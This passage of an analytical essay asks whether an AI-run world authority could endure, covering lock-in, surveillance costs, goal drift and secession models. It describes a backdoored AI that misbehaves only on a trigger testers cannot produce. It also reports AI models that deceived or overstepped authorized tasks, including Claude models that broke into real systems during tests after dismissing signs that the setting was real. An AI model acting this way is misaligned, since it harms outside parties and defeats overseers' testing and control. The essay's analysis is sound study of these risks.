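Whether these figures apply to a world authority depends on what caused the collapses. Ciliberti suggests that age does not protect an empire because its neighbours keep adapting too. A world authority would have no neighbours, so if competition was the main danger, its risk should be much lower. But Scheffer and colleagues list possible causes inside the state, such as growing inequality, environmental damage and institutions that enrich a few at the expense of most people. Ruling the whole world would not remove any of these. Their co-author Tim Kohler told Washington State University that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, whose effect depends on conditions within a society.

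Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, blame the cost of administration. In their model, an empire's territory x changes at the rate

dx/dt = rx(1 − e^(αt))

where *t* is the time since the empire's peak (negative before it), r is the rate of expansion, and α is the rate at which the burden of running the place grows. For Britain they estimate α at about 7 per cent a year, which doubles the burden every ten years. As supporting evidence, they point out that Britain's Colonial Service grew from about 1,000 officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or by 5 to 7 per cent a year. If they are right, AI could help an authority a great deal, because AI officials would be cheap and easy to copy.

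However, the evidence for this explanation is thin. The burden in the model grows with time whether or not the empire does, so every empire must eventually shrink. The 14 cases include Nazi Germany and Napoleonic France, which enemy armies destroyed. Roman and colleagues also removed some sudden losses of territory as probable record-keeping errors, including Portugal's loss of 90 per cent of its area between 1820 and 1822, although Brazil did become independent in 1822. Ciliberti found that empires lasting less than three centuries typically stayed near their greatest size until they suddenly collapsed, which does not look like the effect of a slowly growing burden.

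### How AI could make an authority last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. Founding such an institution would be a case of lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain probable. Their argument assumes a group that has AGI, plenty of time and most of the world's economic and military power. They don't claim that anyone will want to build such an institution, or that the first AGI systems would be good enough to make it possible.

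The institution would first have to preserve its goals. Laws and scriptures contain only what their writers thought to include, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a whole mind instead, either a human mind copied onto a computer or an AI that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant. Later generations could start up a fresh copy and ask it about new cases. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the Constitution means.

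Computers can protect stored information by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption in a year. With three copies, the chance that most of them are corrupted in the same year is about 0.03 per cent. With nine, it is about one in 80 million. If the copies are also far apart, no single earthquake or fire can destroy them all.

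The institution would also need loyal staff. Human officials have their own ambitions, but developers might be able to give an AI a single goal, test it in thousands of simulated crises and inspect its reasoning. Finnveden and colleagues think making AI staff loyal in this way would be easier than the alignment problem AI companies face today. Human-level AI would be enough, and the institution could spend as much as it liked on checking each system, because no competitor could force it to use a faster but less reliable one.

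Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone from becoming strong enough to overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning an AI to watch every person. They estimate that in 2022 it cost about ten dollars an hour to rent computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about 700 trillion dollars a year, several times the world's economic output. But computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade. At those rates, the yearly cost would fall to 2 or 3 trillion dollars in one to three decades. Finnveden and colleagues also think a dominant institution could manage with much less surveillance, because it would mainly have to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space where they could build one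 later.

### Four causes of collapse

Finnveden and colleagues explain why past instability may be a poor guide by discussing four things that have brought governments down, starting with foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreigners can also unsettle a country without invading it. Japan had almost given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853, and the economist Bryan Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer. A world authority would face none of these foreign threats unless part of its territory broke away. AI would contribute here by helping to create the world authority.

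The second cause is ageing and death, since a ruler's successor may want something different. AI systems would not age, and medical advances might stop human rulers from ageing too, though this might not prolong their rule by much. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to AD 1911 ended at a constant rate, half of them within ten years. If old age had been the main reason reigns ended, the rate should have risen with time in power. But new leaders can change a government's goals even when the government survives. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

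The third cause is social change, often the result of new technology. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Finnveden and colleagues expect this disruption to end when people have invented all the major technologies. It could end sooner if one group were so far ahead that no invention would let outsiders overtake it.

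AI might well increase this danger before removing it. A century of technological progress in a decade would bring a century's worth of disruption, and Finnveden and colleagues expect faster thinking to also speed up wars and shifts of power. If events moved ten times as fast, a regime that would otherwise last 220 years would last 22. Finnveden and colleagues see this as a reason for rulers to invest in stability early, since they might otherwise lose power within their own lifetimes.

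The last cause is rebellion. A coup usually needs soldiers or police to join it or at least stand aside, but rulers with a loyal AI army would not depend on human forces. A popular uprising would face a far stronger army that never deserted. Forethought adds that most new minds will probably be artificial, so rulers could design their subjects to be loyal and would not need to watch them.

Copying a loyal human might work less well than designing an AI. Forethought imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with digital copies of himself. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy would pursue its own happiness. Each copy would presumably also want to be in charge.

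Finnveden and colleagues consider their case solid that goals could be preserved and that a dominant institution could suppress its rivals. They are less sure that developers could align AI systems and keep them aligned. They know of no credible objection, but they can't show that they have identified every way an AI's goals might change. They are most confident that an authority could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by halting all growth and technological progress. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they put the probability that this is feasible at 20 per cent or more.

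Rulers would not need all these methods from the start. Forethought uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which they secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure it for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. To last a million years, they would have to succeed 17 times in a row. If they had a 90 per cent chance of success each time, they would have a 17 per cent chance of lasting that long. At 99 per cent each time, the chance would be 84 per cent. So the process could work, provided that each period were at least as safe as the one before it, despite being twice as long.

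### Would an AI keep its goals?

An AI that governed the world would have to learn about it, and what it learned could change its goals. Error correction would not prevent this, because a program's outlook can change even when the computer runs it perfectly. Learning might not affect an AI's goals if they were separate from the rest of its thinking, but in people, values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and beliefs. An AI's goals also depend on its concepts. If its understanding of "person" or "harm" changes, an instruction to prevent harm to people may take on a new meaning.

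Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, tested state. Copies that had learned little could supervise copies that had learned a lot. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them argue about any differences.

It would still be hard to tell a change of goals from a sensible response to new facts. Suppose the founders told an AI to preserve democracy, and centuries later most voters are digital minds that can copy themselves the night before an election. A fresh copy of the original AI would have to learn a lot about such voters before it could judge whether each duplicate voter should have a vote, and by then its own goals might have changed too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving the fresh copy a short, accurate summary and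 asking whether the new policy breaks a rule it never wanted broken. However, its answer may depend on how the summary is worded.

If the copies could not agree, a cautious institution could pick a tolerable option and avoid the subject afterwards. It could even ban philosophical research, and then technological research, to stop new questions from arising. This might well preserve the founders' goals, but the authority would have to control everyone's research indefinitely and face new dangers with existing technology. Finnveden and colleagues' confidence about the first few million years therefore depends partly on an option that few founders would want.

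### Faults that all the copies share

The calculation with nine copies assumed that each fails independently. But copies of one AI have the same design, so they share its flaws. If each copy still has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, but one failure in ten has a cause that disables every copy at once, the chance of losing them all is at least 0.1 per cent a year, however many there are. The system would then last at most a thousand years on average. For an even chance of lasting a million years, no more than about one failure in 14,000 could have such a cause.

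Resetting the AI would not help if the flaw was already in the original version. Finnveden and colleagues describe a system that behaves badly only when it sees something its testers cannot produce, such as the two prime factors of an enormous number. The testers might test the AI for centuries without triggering the bad behaviour, while an outsider who had created the number by multiplying two primes could trigger it by supplying them. The only ways to catch such a system would be to understand its internal workings or to supervise it closely whenever it met something new.

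An authority could reduce the danger by using several AI systems with different designs. But these systems might interpret its goals differently and come into conflict, so Finnveden and colleagues prefer a central interpreter, perhaps with several members who settle their differences before anyone acts. Centralisation also creates a target for hackers. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity when judging whether a dominant institution could defend itself, because an attack that would do limited damage in a divided world might be disastrous in a centralised one.

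The AI systems of 2026 were not nearly reliable enough to sustain such an authority. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. That month Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, although Anthropic found no attempt to hide their actions.

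These failures do not refute Finnveden and colleagues, who describe what an institution could build with plenty of time and no competitors. OpenAI's tests also caught the problem before release. The Claude incidents are more awkward for the proposal because Finnveden and colleagues want to test AI systems in simulated crises that are hard to tell from real ones. A system tested this way for long enough might treat a real crisis as another simulation, much as the Claude models did.

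### Would it decay anyway?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) doubts that an immortal ruler would have stable values. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but programmers keep adapting it to new needs until it becomes too tangled to change safely. Hanson says in the interview *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* that people usually end up throwing such systems away.

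Hanson suggests in *Will World Government Rot?* that global governance could make the whole world system more prone to decay. When a firm decays, its customers can switch to another, and many empires were replaced in a similar way, but nothing outside a world authority could take its place.

This is a good reason to expect a world authority to become less competent, but a weaker reason to expect it to fall. If nobody could replace it, it might govern badly for a very long time, until it met a shock it could no longer handle. It could also restart from a clean copy of its software, which no human civil service can do, though an old copy might be badly suited to a changed world. Hanson does not rely on decay to limit the danger, and in *Beware Competent World Govt* he says the most worrying possibility is a world government that is competent but has bad values.

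Natural disasters would also matter over a million years. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that they have about a one in 10,000 chance of permanently ending human civilisation this century. That is about 0.0001 per cent a year, which is more than the total risk an authority could face and still have an even chance of lasting a million years. But an AI authority should be safer than people are. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions are dangerous mainly because their dust blocks the sun and kills crops. AI systems running on nuclear power would not need crops, and disease would not affect them.

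Some dangers would defeat any authority. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) points out that nobody could prevent the end of the universe, so strictly speaking nothing could meet Bostrom's requirement that a singleton be able to prevent every threat to its existence. Hanson expects competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Neither threat makes much difference to whether an authority could last a million years.

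### AI and repression in practice

China provides some evidence of how AI already helps a government stay in power. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition AI. It used 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and areas that had bought more later had less unrest.

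Beraja and colleagues also found that repression was good for the AI industry. Firms that won these contracts later developed more products for both government and commercial customers and became more likely to export, with no detectable harm to firms without contracts. Beraja and colleagues conclude that the regime's spending on political control can stimulate innovation, which helps entrench the regime. This weakens the hope that repressive governments will fall behind because they stifle invention.

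The study covers a few years in one country, where the AI helped human police deal with local protests. It provides little evidence about coups, which usually begin among people the cameras are supposed to protect. The unrest figures come from GDELT, a database built from news reports, so if local officials got better at keeping protests out of the news while buying cameras, the data would overstate the fall in unrest. Still, the result supports the claim that AI makes popular revolt harder, and a world ruler would have much better AI than the Chinese police had in 2020.

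The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could also make autocrats worse at governing. People who fear punishment hide what they think, and officials report what their superiors want to hear. An AI that learns from this information will repeat the errors in it, and the ruler may trust the result more because it came from a machine. In a democracy, elections and a free press can expose such mistakes.

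Both arguments could be right. AI might help a government suppress protests about a failing policy and also keep it from learning why the policy is failing. The government would then look stable while its problems grew. Ciliberti's finding that many empires collapsed without first losing territory is consistent with the idea that serious weakness can stay hidden.

A world ruler would have better ways to learn some things. Satellites and sensors can measure a harvest without relying on a frightened official, and AI inspectors would have no careers to protect. But developers often train AI on human approval, which can teach it to tell people what they want to hear, and an AI that answered to a dictator would be under strong pressure to do the same. Cameras also can't show what people would say if they were free to speak. A world ruler would have no foreign newspapers to read or foreign economies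 to compare with its own. The Soviet officials Caplan describes lost faith when they saw how people in other countries lived, but the same comparison could have shown them what to fix.

The more an authority needed its subjects, the more these mistakes would shorten its rule. A ruler who relied on human workers and soldiers could fall after misjudging them, while a fully automated authority could misjudge its subjects for centuries and survive, as long as it correctly understood its own machines.

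### The four scenarios

An authority formed by a company or national project would probably start with human rulers, and at first it would have many of the weaknesses of older regimes. Its leaders could die, quarrel or lose control of their staff. They could avoid these problems by handing more and more decisions to AI, but then the authority's survival would depend on an alignment method that they might have developed in a hurry.

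A coalition would have more rulers who could fall out, but AI might help hold them together. Forethought suggests that two countries could agree to build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty between them, if each could verify the other's systems. Members who didn't trust one another might insist on building their systems separately. Separate systems would protect the coalition against faults that all copies share, though they might interpret the treaty differently.

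A ruling AI would have no succession problem and could do without human officials, but it would last only as long as its goals and software did. If people had designed it to rule, they might have tested whether its goals were stable. If it had taken power because alignment failed, nobody would have done so, and it would have to solve the alignment problem itself before it could safely build a more capable successor.

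## Pressure to secede

A world authority can survive a secession and still lose its position. If one region broke away and the authority could not bring it back, the world would again have more than one independent power, and the authority would no longer be a singleton. Ordinary states often survive such losses. France gave up Algeria in 1962 and went on much as before, with the same neighbours and rivals. A world authority that lost a region would have a foreign rival for the first time, and would face the outside threats whose absence was supposed to keep it safe.

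Secession is the withdrawal of a territory or group, with its people and resources, from an authority's rule. Rebels may instead want to replace the government and keep the state whole. Emigrants leave the territory behind, but under a world authority they would have nowhere on Earth to go that was outside its rule. Autonomy means that a region makes many of its own laws while the central government keeps final authority. If the world authority released a region but could retake it at will, the region would only have autonomy, even if it had its own flag and passports.

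Autonomy can make people more content to stay in a country, but not always. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) describes a model in which giving regions a little more power can make a centralised country more likely to break up, but makes an already decentralised country less likely to do so. Some scholars think federal institutions made it easier for Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union to break up.

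### The size of nations

*On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) sets out the standard model of why people would want to leave a large state. A large state costs each taxpayer less, because more people share the expense of its courts, roads and army. But it also contains more people who disagree about what their shared government should do.

The model spreads the world's people evenly along a line of length 1. A person's place on the line stands for both location and opinions, so neighbours think alike. Each state covers one stretch of the line and has one government, which costs k however many people it serves. Everyone in a state pays the same tax. A government is worth g to someone who lives right beside it. It is worth ga × d less to someone at distance d, where the parameter a measures how quickly the value falls with distance.

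If there are N equal states, each with its government in the middle, people live on average 1/(4N) away from their government. The total cost to the world is

C(N) = ga/(4N) + kN

Adding states shrinks the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest at

N = √(ga/4k)

If ga is 400k, the best number of states is 10, at a total cost of 20k. A single world state would spend less on government, but most people would be far from the only government, so the total cost would rise to 101k.

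One state costs ga/4 + k and two cost ga/8 + 2k, so a single state is better than two only if ga is below 8k. If ga were 400k, a figure used only for illustration, disagreement would have to matter a fiftieth as much before one state became the best arrangement.

Alesina and Spolaore also found that people who vote on borders create too many states. They create √(ga/2k), which is 14 in the example. When the world goes from N states to N + 1, everyone's tax rises by k. The average person is then 1/(4N(N + 1)) closer to a government, but the median voter is closer by twice that amount. A majority can therefore vote for a split that harms everyone else more than it benefits the majority. The waste is small in the example, since 14 states cost about 21k in total.

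The same bias means that a majority would vote to split a world state in two once ga passed 4k, although a single state would remain more efficient until ga reached 8k. But the two halves might not last. Between those values, people at the border would be better off in whichever half was slightly larger, so the larger half would tend to absorb the smaller.

A region that seceded on its own would have to pay the full cost of its own government. If it lay at the end of the line and held a share z of the world's people, its tax would rise from k to k/z, and a majority there would want to leave only if ga was above 2k/z. This threshold is 20k for a region with a tenth of the world's people and 200k for one with a hundredth. Unanimity is harder to reach. *Coalitional Stability and Economic Efficiency* (Dahm, 2002) gives a condition which implies that no region would leave unanimously until ga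 passed about 19.8k. The first region to leave would hold about 18 per cent of the world's people.

Some evidence supports the model's main ideas. Spolaore cites research that found more municipalities in Japan than would be efficient, and other work in which linguistic, cultural and genetic distances helped to explain how Yugoslavia broke up. But the claim that voting produces too many states depends on losses growing in proportion to distance. If a small people at the edge suffered terribly under the common government while everyone else was fairly content, that people could never win a world vote, and there would be too few states.

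### Paying regions to stay

A government could compensate the people who dislike it most. Spolaore uses an example with three equal regions, North, Centre and South. Suppose a separate government would cost each person 3, while a shared one would cost 1. The shared government suits the Centre perfectly, but it suits the North and South less well, which is equivalent to a loss of 2.5 for each person there. They vote to leave because this loss is greater than the 2 they save. But for every three people, one from each region, the shared government saves 6 in total, which is more than the 5 lost in the North and South. If each person in the Centre paid an extra 1.67 and each person in the other regions received 0.83, everyone would be better off under the shared government.

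Governments rarely pay discontented regions to stay. Nobody can easily measure how much a region dislikes its government, and the payments might go from poor regions to rich ones. The region also has to trust the centre to keep paying after the chance to leave has passed. Spolaore's example of a solution is a 1971 treaty between Italy and Austria about Bolzano, a German-speaking province of Italy. The province received more autonomy, and disputes were to go to the International Court of Justice.

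A world authority could not offer this kind of guarantee, because there would be no outside state to sign the treaty, as Austria did, and no court outside its control. It might build its AI systems to honour the agreement even if it later ordered them not to, much as Forethought proposes for treaties between countries. But the region would have to be able to inspect those systems, both at the start and after every update.

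Payments based on income are much more common, and they can make secession more likely by giving rich regions a reason to leave. In an AI economy, people in a region with most of the chip factories or power stations might resent supporting everyone else, and losing that region would harm the authority more than losing any other.

### AI pulls both ways

AI could help a single authority satisfy a population with more varied preferences. Human governments often apply one rule everywhere because exceptions take up officials' time. AI officials could write a different building code for every town, work in every language and ask every resident what they want. People would then lose less by living far from the centre.

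But AI could also reduce k, the cost of running a government. A state of 50,000 people cannot train enough specialists to match the civil service of a large country, but it could run the same software. Small regions could then afford to secede and govern themselves.

Only the ratio of a to k affects the number of states.

| Effect of AI | Best number of states | Number under voting |
|---|---|---|
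| None (ga = 400k) | 10 | 14 |
| a falls to a quarter | 5 | 7 |
| k falls to a quarter | 20 | 28 |
| Both fall to a quarter | 10 | 14 |

In this example, advances in AI would favour a single state only if they reduced a more than fifty times as much as they reduced k. That seems unlikely, because some policies, such as who may build the most powerful weapons and how to divide the resources of space, would have to be the same everywhere. Many people also value self-government for its own sake, and would object to foreign rule even if it provided excellent services.

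Trade has favoured both larger and smaller states in the past. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, point out that the number of countries fell from 125 to 54 during the first wave of globalisation, between 1830 and 1914, but has risen during the second, since 1950. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, argue that the recent rise occurred because open markets let even a small ethnic or linguistic group prosper in its own state by selling to the whole world. A region leaving a world authority could not count on open markets. If the authority controlled the rest of the world economy, it could refuse to sell the region chips or anything else.

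Defence may also remain expensive even if the civil service becomes much cheaper. If the side with more computing power usually wins, a small state would need as much protection as a large one but would have fewer people to pay for it.

### Can force hold a world state together?

In the Alesina and Spolaore model, people secede when a state gives them poor value. Wendt, whose theory describes five stages ending in a world state, thinks they secede because their rulers do not treat them as equals. He thinks that if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the Second World War, either their subjects would have revolted and broken up the empire, or the Axis would have come to recognise them as equals and so created a world state.

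Wendt accepts that a world state could use force against secession, and thinks this would make it more stable than any system of independent states. A world state would treat secession as a crime, whereas separate states would have gone to war. But he does not think force is enough, because people's demands change, and some states have broken up despite trying to crush such demands. He also accepts that an outside shock might cause a world state to fall apart temporarily.

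Kant feared that a world state would be a despotism. Wendt accepts that a government with a monopoly of legitimate force could be despotic, but says a despotic one would not last, because people would go on struggling for recognition. He admits that each person's voice would count for very little in a state of eight billion, but replies that large democracies already have this problem and ease it by electing representatives and leaving local matters to local bodies. People may also accept a government because it protects their equal status or makes them better off. He also asks whether the present system is any less despotic, since a powerful state can kill foreigners without having to answer to them.

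Much of this reply depends on how the world state formed. Wendt expects states to create it by recognising one another as equals, which makes a despotic result unlikely. An authority that arose from an AI project's decisive strategic advantage would have skipped that process, and its rulers might never have needed anyone's recognition.

Wendt thinks nations must gain recognition before they can freely join something larger, so he concludes that a world state would have to embrace national differences. This might satisfy many groups, but recognition does not always end the wish to leave. Scots have equal rights in Britain, their own parliament and wide acceptance as a nation, yet about 45 per cent of voters in Scotland's 2014 referendum chose independence. Wendt could answer that Scots lacked full recognition as a group, but if only a sovereign state counts as full recognition, no world state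 could provide it.

### A community with no outsiders

People often define their own group by contrast with another. A world state that included everyone might lack the shared identity that leads people to accept decisions they dislike. Wendt raises this objection to his own position, because he has argued that a person or a state needs recognition from someone else.

His first answer is that a world state and its members could recognise each other, as citizens and their governments do now. His second is that a world state could define itself against the past. Germany today partly defines itself against the Nazi state, and a world state could do the same with the age of wars between nations. This might work for a few generations, but after a thousand years of peace those wars could mean as little to people as the wars of Assyria do now.

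Abizadeh (2005), in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, thinks the objection rests on a mistake. Hegel argued that a person can see themselves as a self only if someone else recognises them, and Charles Taylor that a person's sense of self develops in conversation with others. Abizadeh replies that even if both were right about individuals, it would not follow that a group needs another group. That inference commits the fallacy of composition, which is to assume that whatever is true of the parts is true of the whole. Each member of a worldwide community would have billions of other people to talk to and be recognised by. He concludes that a global identity is coherent, though it may face many obstacles.

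If Abizadeh is right, a world state does not need to define itself against its past for lack of foreigners. But his argument is a problem for Wendt, who explains much of history by states' need for recognition from other states. Wendt would have to show that people want such recognition for their group. He tries to do this by pointing out that members of an unrecognised state are themselves in danger.

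Even if a political union does not logically need outsiders, having an enemy may help hold it together. Spolaore calls this "Sallust's Theorem", after the Roman historian who thought that fear of Carthage had kept Rome united. Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if aliens threatened it.

In *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, Alesina and Spolaore (2000) add this idea to their model through a probability p that people from different states come into conflict and an amount e at stake for each person. States then pay for defence, and small states pay more per head. As p falls, people can afford to live in smaller states, so Alesina and Spolaore expect break-ups when international tension declines, as happened at the end of the Cold War.

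A single world state has no foreign enemies, but breaking it up would create some. In the model, a split into two would cost each person pe/4 in defence, which raises the point at which a majority votes to split from 4k to 4k + pe. Fear of the wars that might follow a breakup could therefore hold a world state together. But a long peace might convince people that p was low and that they could safely leave.

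### Suppression without soldiers

Wendt's claim that force cannot hold a world state together rests on one view about what people want and another about what they can achieve. AI does little to weaken the first. People whom a ruler treats as worthless would probably still want to leave, unless the ruler also used AI to change what they wanted.

The second has depended partly on the limits of human armies. In 1974, Portuguese officers tired of fighting independence movements in Africa overthrew their own government, and within two years Portugal's African colonies were independent. A loyal AI army would remove that limit, and evidence from China already suggests that AI makes protest easier to contain.

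In Spolaore's simple model of a war of secession, each side decides how much to spend on weapons, and the rebels' chance of success is their share of all the weapons. In the example with the North, Centre and South, the two outer regions would have a one in three chance of breaking away. This assumes that money buys both sides equally effective weapons. If AI made the Centre's spending a hundred times as effective, the rebels' chance would fall to about 0.5 per cent.

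Over a long enough period, the authority might not survive even a small chance of successful secession. If people tried to secede once every 25 years, each time with a 0.5 per cent chance, the probability that some attempt succeeded would be 18 per cent after a thousand years and 87 per cent after ten thousand. Wendt's claim is only about the long run, so it could still be true, provided that people keep trying and their chances don't shrink towards zero. But a ruler who learned from each attempt, or who controlled everything the rebels could use as a weapon, might eventually leave them with no chance at all. Regions could then keep struggling to be free, as John Rawls expected under a world government, without making it the "fragile empire" he described.

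Secession might be more likely to succeed if it began inside the authority's own forces. In AD 260 the Roman general Postumus took control of Gaul, then soon Britain and Spain, and his breakaway empire lasted until 274. A governor who commanded a continent's robot army could do something similar. The central government could prevent this by commanding every machine directly, but then a single successful hacker might be able to free all the provinces at once.

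The pressure to leave would also depend on who ruled. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, voters put the government in the middle of the line, but a company or national project would put it wherever its own leaders stood. If they stood at one end, the average distance to the government would double, and two well-placed states would be better than this single state once ga exceeded about 2.7k. Such a ruler would create more discontent than an elected world government and have less reason to care about it. Spolaore notes that dictators tend to build states that are too large, since they profit from size and can ignore most of their subjects' complaints.

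In a coalition project, members that kept their own armies and AI systems could leave more easily than a conquered region could. This would force the coalition to take their complaints seriously, but a single important member might also be able to break up the coalition by leaving. A ruling AI could adapt its policies to each region without favouring a homeland. It might also not want anyone's respect, in which case Hegel's point about the unsatisfied master would not apply.

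### A right to leave

A region's ability to leave is separate from its right to leave. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that a group has a right to secede unilaterally only as a remedy for serious injustice, such as mass violations of human rights or the unjust seizure of its territory, and only if it has no better way to end that injustice. The Baltic states, which the Soviet Union annexed in 1940, are a clear case. A group without such a grievance may still negotiate its departure or use a constitutional procedure.

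Others base the right to secede on choice. The philosopher Christopher Wellman compares secession to divorce, in which neither partner has to prove that the other was cruel. He thinks a region has a right to secede if most of its people want their own state and both the new state and what remains of the old one can govern properly.

Buchanan objects that if regions could secede by choice, a government that feared losing one would avoid giving it a parliament or letting it grow rich, since both would make independence easier. Regions could also threaten to leave whenever they lost a vote. If only injustice creates the right to secede, a government can keep its territory by governing justly. Wellman's supporters can answer that this rule would keep a permanent minority in a state it dislikes as long as the state treated it decently.

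On either view, a right to secede would be hard to enforce against a world authority. Today other governments can judge whether a region has suffered injustice, recognise its independence and trade with it. A world authority would itself judge claims of injustice against it and count the votes in any referendum. Yet people would need the option to secede more than they do now, because they could no longer move to another country. The case for allowing secession by choice therefore seems stronger against a world authority than against an ordinary state.

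Some constitutions have exit procedures. Ethiopia's allows secession after a two-thirds vote in the region's legislature and a majority in a referendum, though no region has left under it. Nevis may leave its federation with St Kitts if two-thirds of its voters agree, but only about 62 per cent did in 1998. The European Union lets a member leave two years after giving notice, even without an agreement. The Soviet constitution also included a right to secede, but when republics tried to use it, Moscow passed a law in 1990 that required approval by two-thirds of all voters and a wait of up to five years.

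Other constitutions forbid secession or make it very hard. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1869 that a state could leave only through revolution or with the consent of the other states. In Spain, as Dahm explains, a region's independence would require a two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament, a general election, another two-thirds vote in both new houses and a referendum. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that Quebec could not leave on its own authority, but that a clear vote for independence would oblige the rest of the country to negotiate.

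Dahm also found that a two-thirds rule lets many arrangements survive in Alesina and Spolaore's model, because a minority can block change. With ga at 400k, any number of equal states from 6 to 14 would last, including the best number, 10. But if something moved the world from 10 states to 12, there wouldn't be enough votes to move it back. A world authority with a strict exit rule would similarly tend to keep its original borders and powers, even if they were bad.

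An easy exit would reassure people nervous about joining, and it could persuade governments to found a coalition in the first place. It would also let a member with vital chip factories demand favours in return for staying. One compromise is to make departure slow but certain, with a vote, a second vote some years later and then independence. The authority could still break its word, so the members would have to keep enough power of their own to deter this.

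### Leaving to build dangerous AI

Suppose a region votes to secede because the world authority forbids it to build a kind of AI that could kill people everywhere in an accident. On Buchanan's view, the region has no right to secede if it has suffered no injustice. On Wellman's view, it may have a right to its own government, but that right does not include putting everyone else in danger.

Both views would therefore allow the authority to stop the AI project, and under Wellman's view it might also have to let the region secede. The region could take over its own courts, taxes and schools while outside inspectors monitored its data centres. Even a region that had suffered terrible injustice could reasonably be required to accept inspection, although it would have good reason to want inspectors who did not work for its former rulers.

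The chance of an AI disaster also rises with the number of independent projects. If 14 states each had a 1 per cent chance per decade of causing one, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 13 per cent per decade. A single authority would have fewer chances to fail, but its mistakes would affect everyone, and no other state would exist to notice them or try something different.

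The case is hard because the region may need dangerous AI to stay independent. If it allowed inspection and gave up powerful AI, it would have no defence if the authority changed its mind, but keeping AI strong enough to deter a world authority would make it a threat to everyone else. Nuclear weapons pose the same problem, but a state can keep a nuclear deterrent in a silo for decades without using it, whereas it might have to keep improving an AI to stop the other side from getting ahead.

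AI safety would also give the authority an obvious excuse to refuse any region independence. Almost any modern economy would have computers that could train some kind of AI, so rulers could always claim they were blocking secession for safety reasons. An exit procedure would need a definition of dangerous AI that the region accepted in advance, and a way to settle disputes about it outside the authority's control.

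### Settlements in space

Distance would make secession easier. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so an authority on Earth could not direct a fight there in real time, but it could get forces there within months. It would have far less control over settlements around other stars. If a settlement ten light years away declared independence, the news would take ten years to reach Earth, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another hundred years to arrive. By then the settlers would have had 110 years to prepare, and with advanced AI they might be far stronger than the forces the fleet was built to fight.

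In Alesina and Spolaore's terms, settlers beyond Earth would be very far from the government, and cheap AI administration would let even a small settlement run itself. The settlement would get little in return for its taxes, because Earth could not send help in time.

The moral case for letting settlers secede is also stronger than the case for secession on Earth. One objection to secession is that it takes land in which the rest of the country has a stake, but settlers on an empty world would leave with what they had built themselves. Wellman's view would allow them to secede if they could govern themselves, since their departure would hardly affect government on Earth. Buchanan's view would require an injustice, and people born there might think it unjust to be ruled by a government that learned of every emergency ten years late. People on Earth could reply that the resources of space belong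 to everyone, and that the first settlers should not be able to claim a whole star.

Independent settlements could also be dangerous. They might build weapons that Earth could not inspect, or begin the wasteful race for resources that Hanson's model predicts. An authority that wanted to prevent this would have to act before the ships left. It could forbid settlement, or send AI systems with the settlers to enforce its laws without waiting for orders. Those systems would have to interpret the laws over thousands of years, in places their makers had never seen. If they came to disagree with the authority on Earth, they would be the ones to secede, and they would already control the local army.

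## Whether it would become a tyranny

People who cannot leave a world authority have to live with whatever it becomes, and many philosophers since Kant have expected it to become a tyranny. Kant makes his argument in part of one sentence of *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his 1795 essay on peace. He thought that laws lose strength as a government's territory grows, so a world government would have very weak laws and would be a "soulless despotism". It would stifle the "seeds of the good" and then collapse into anarchy.

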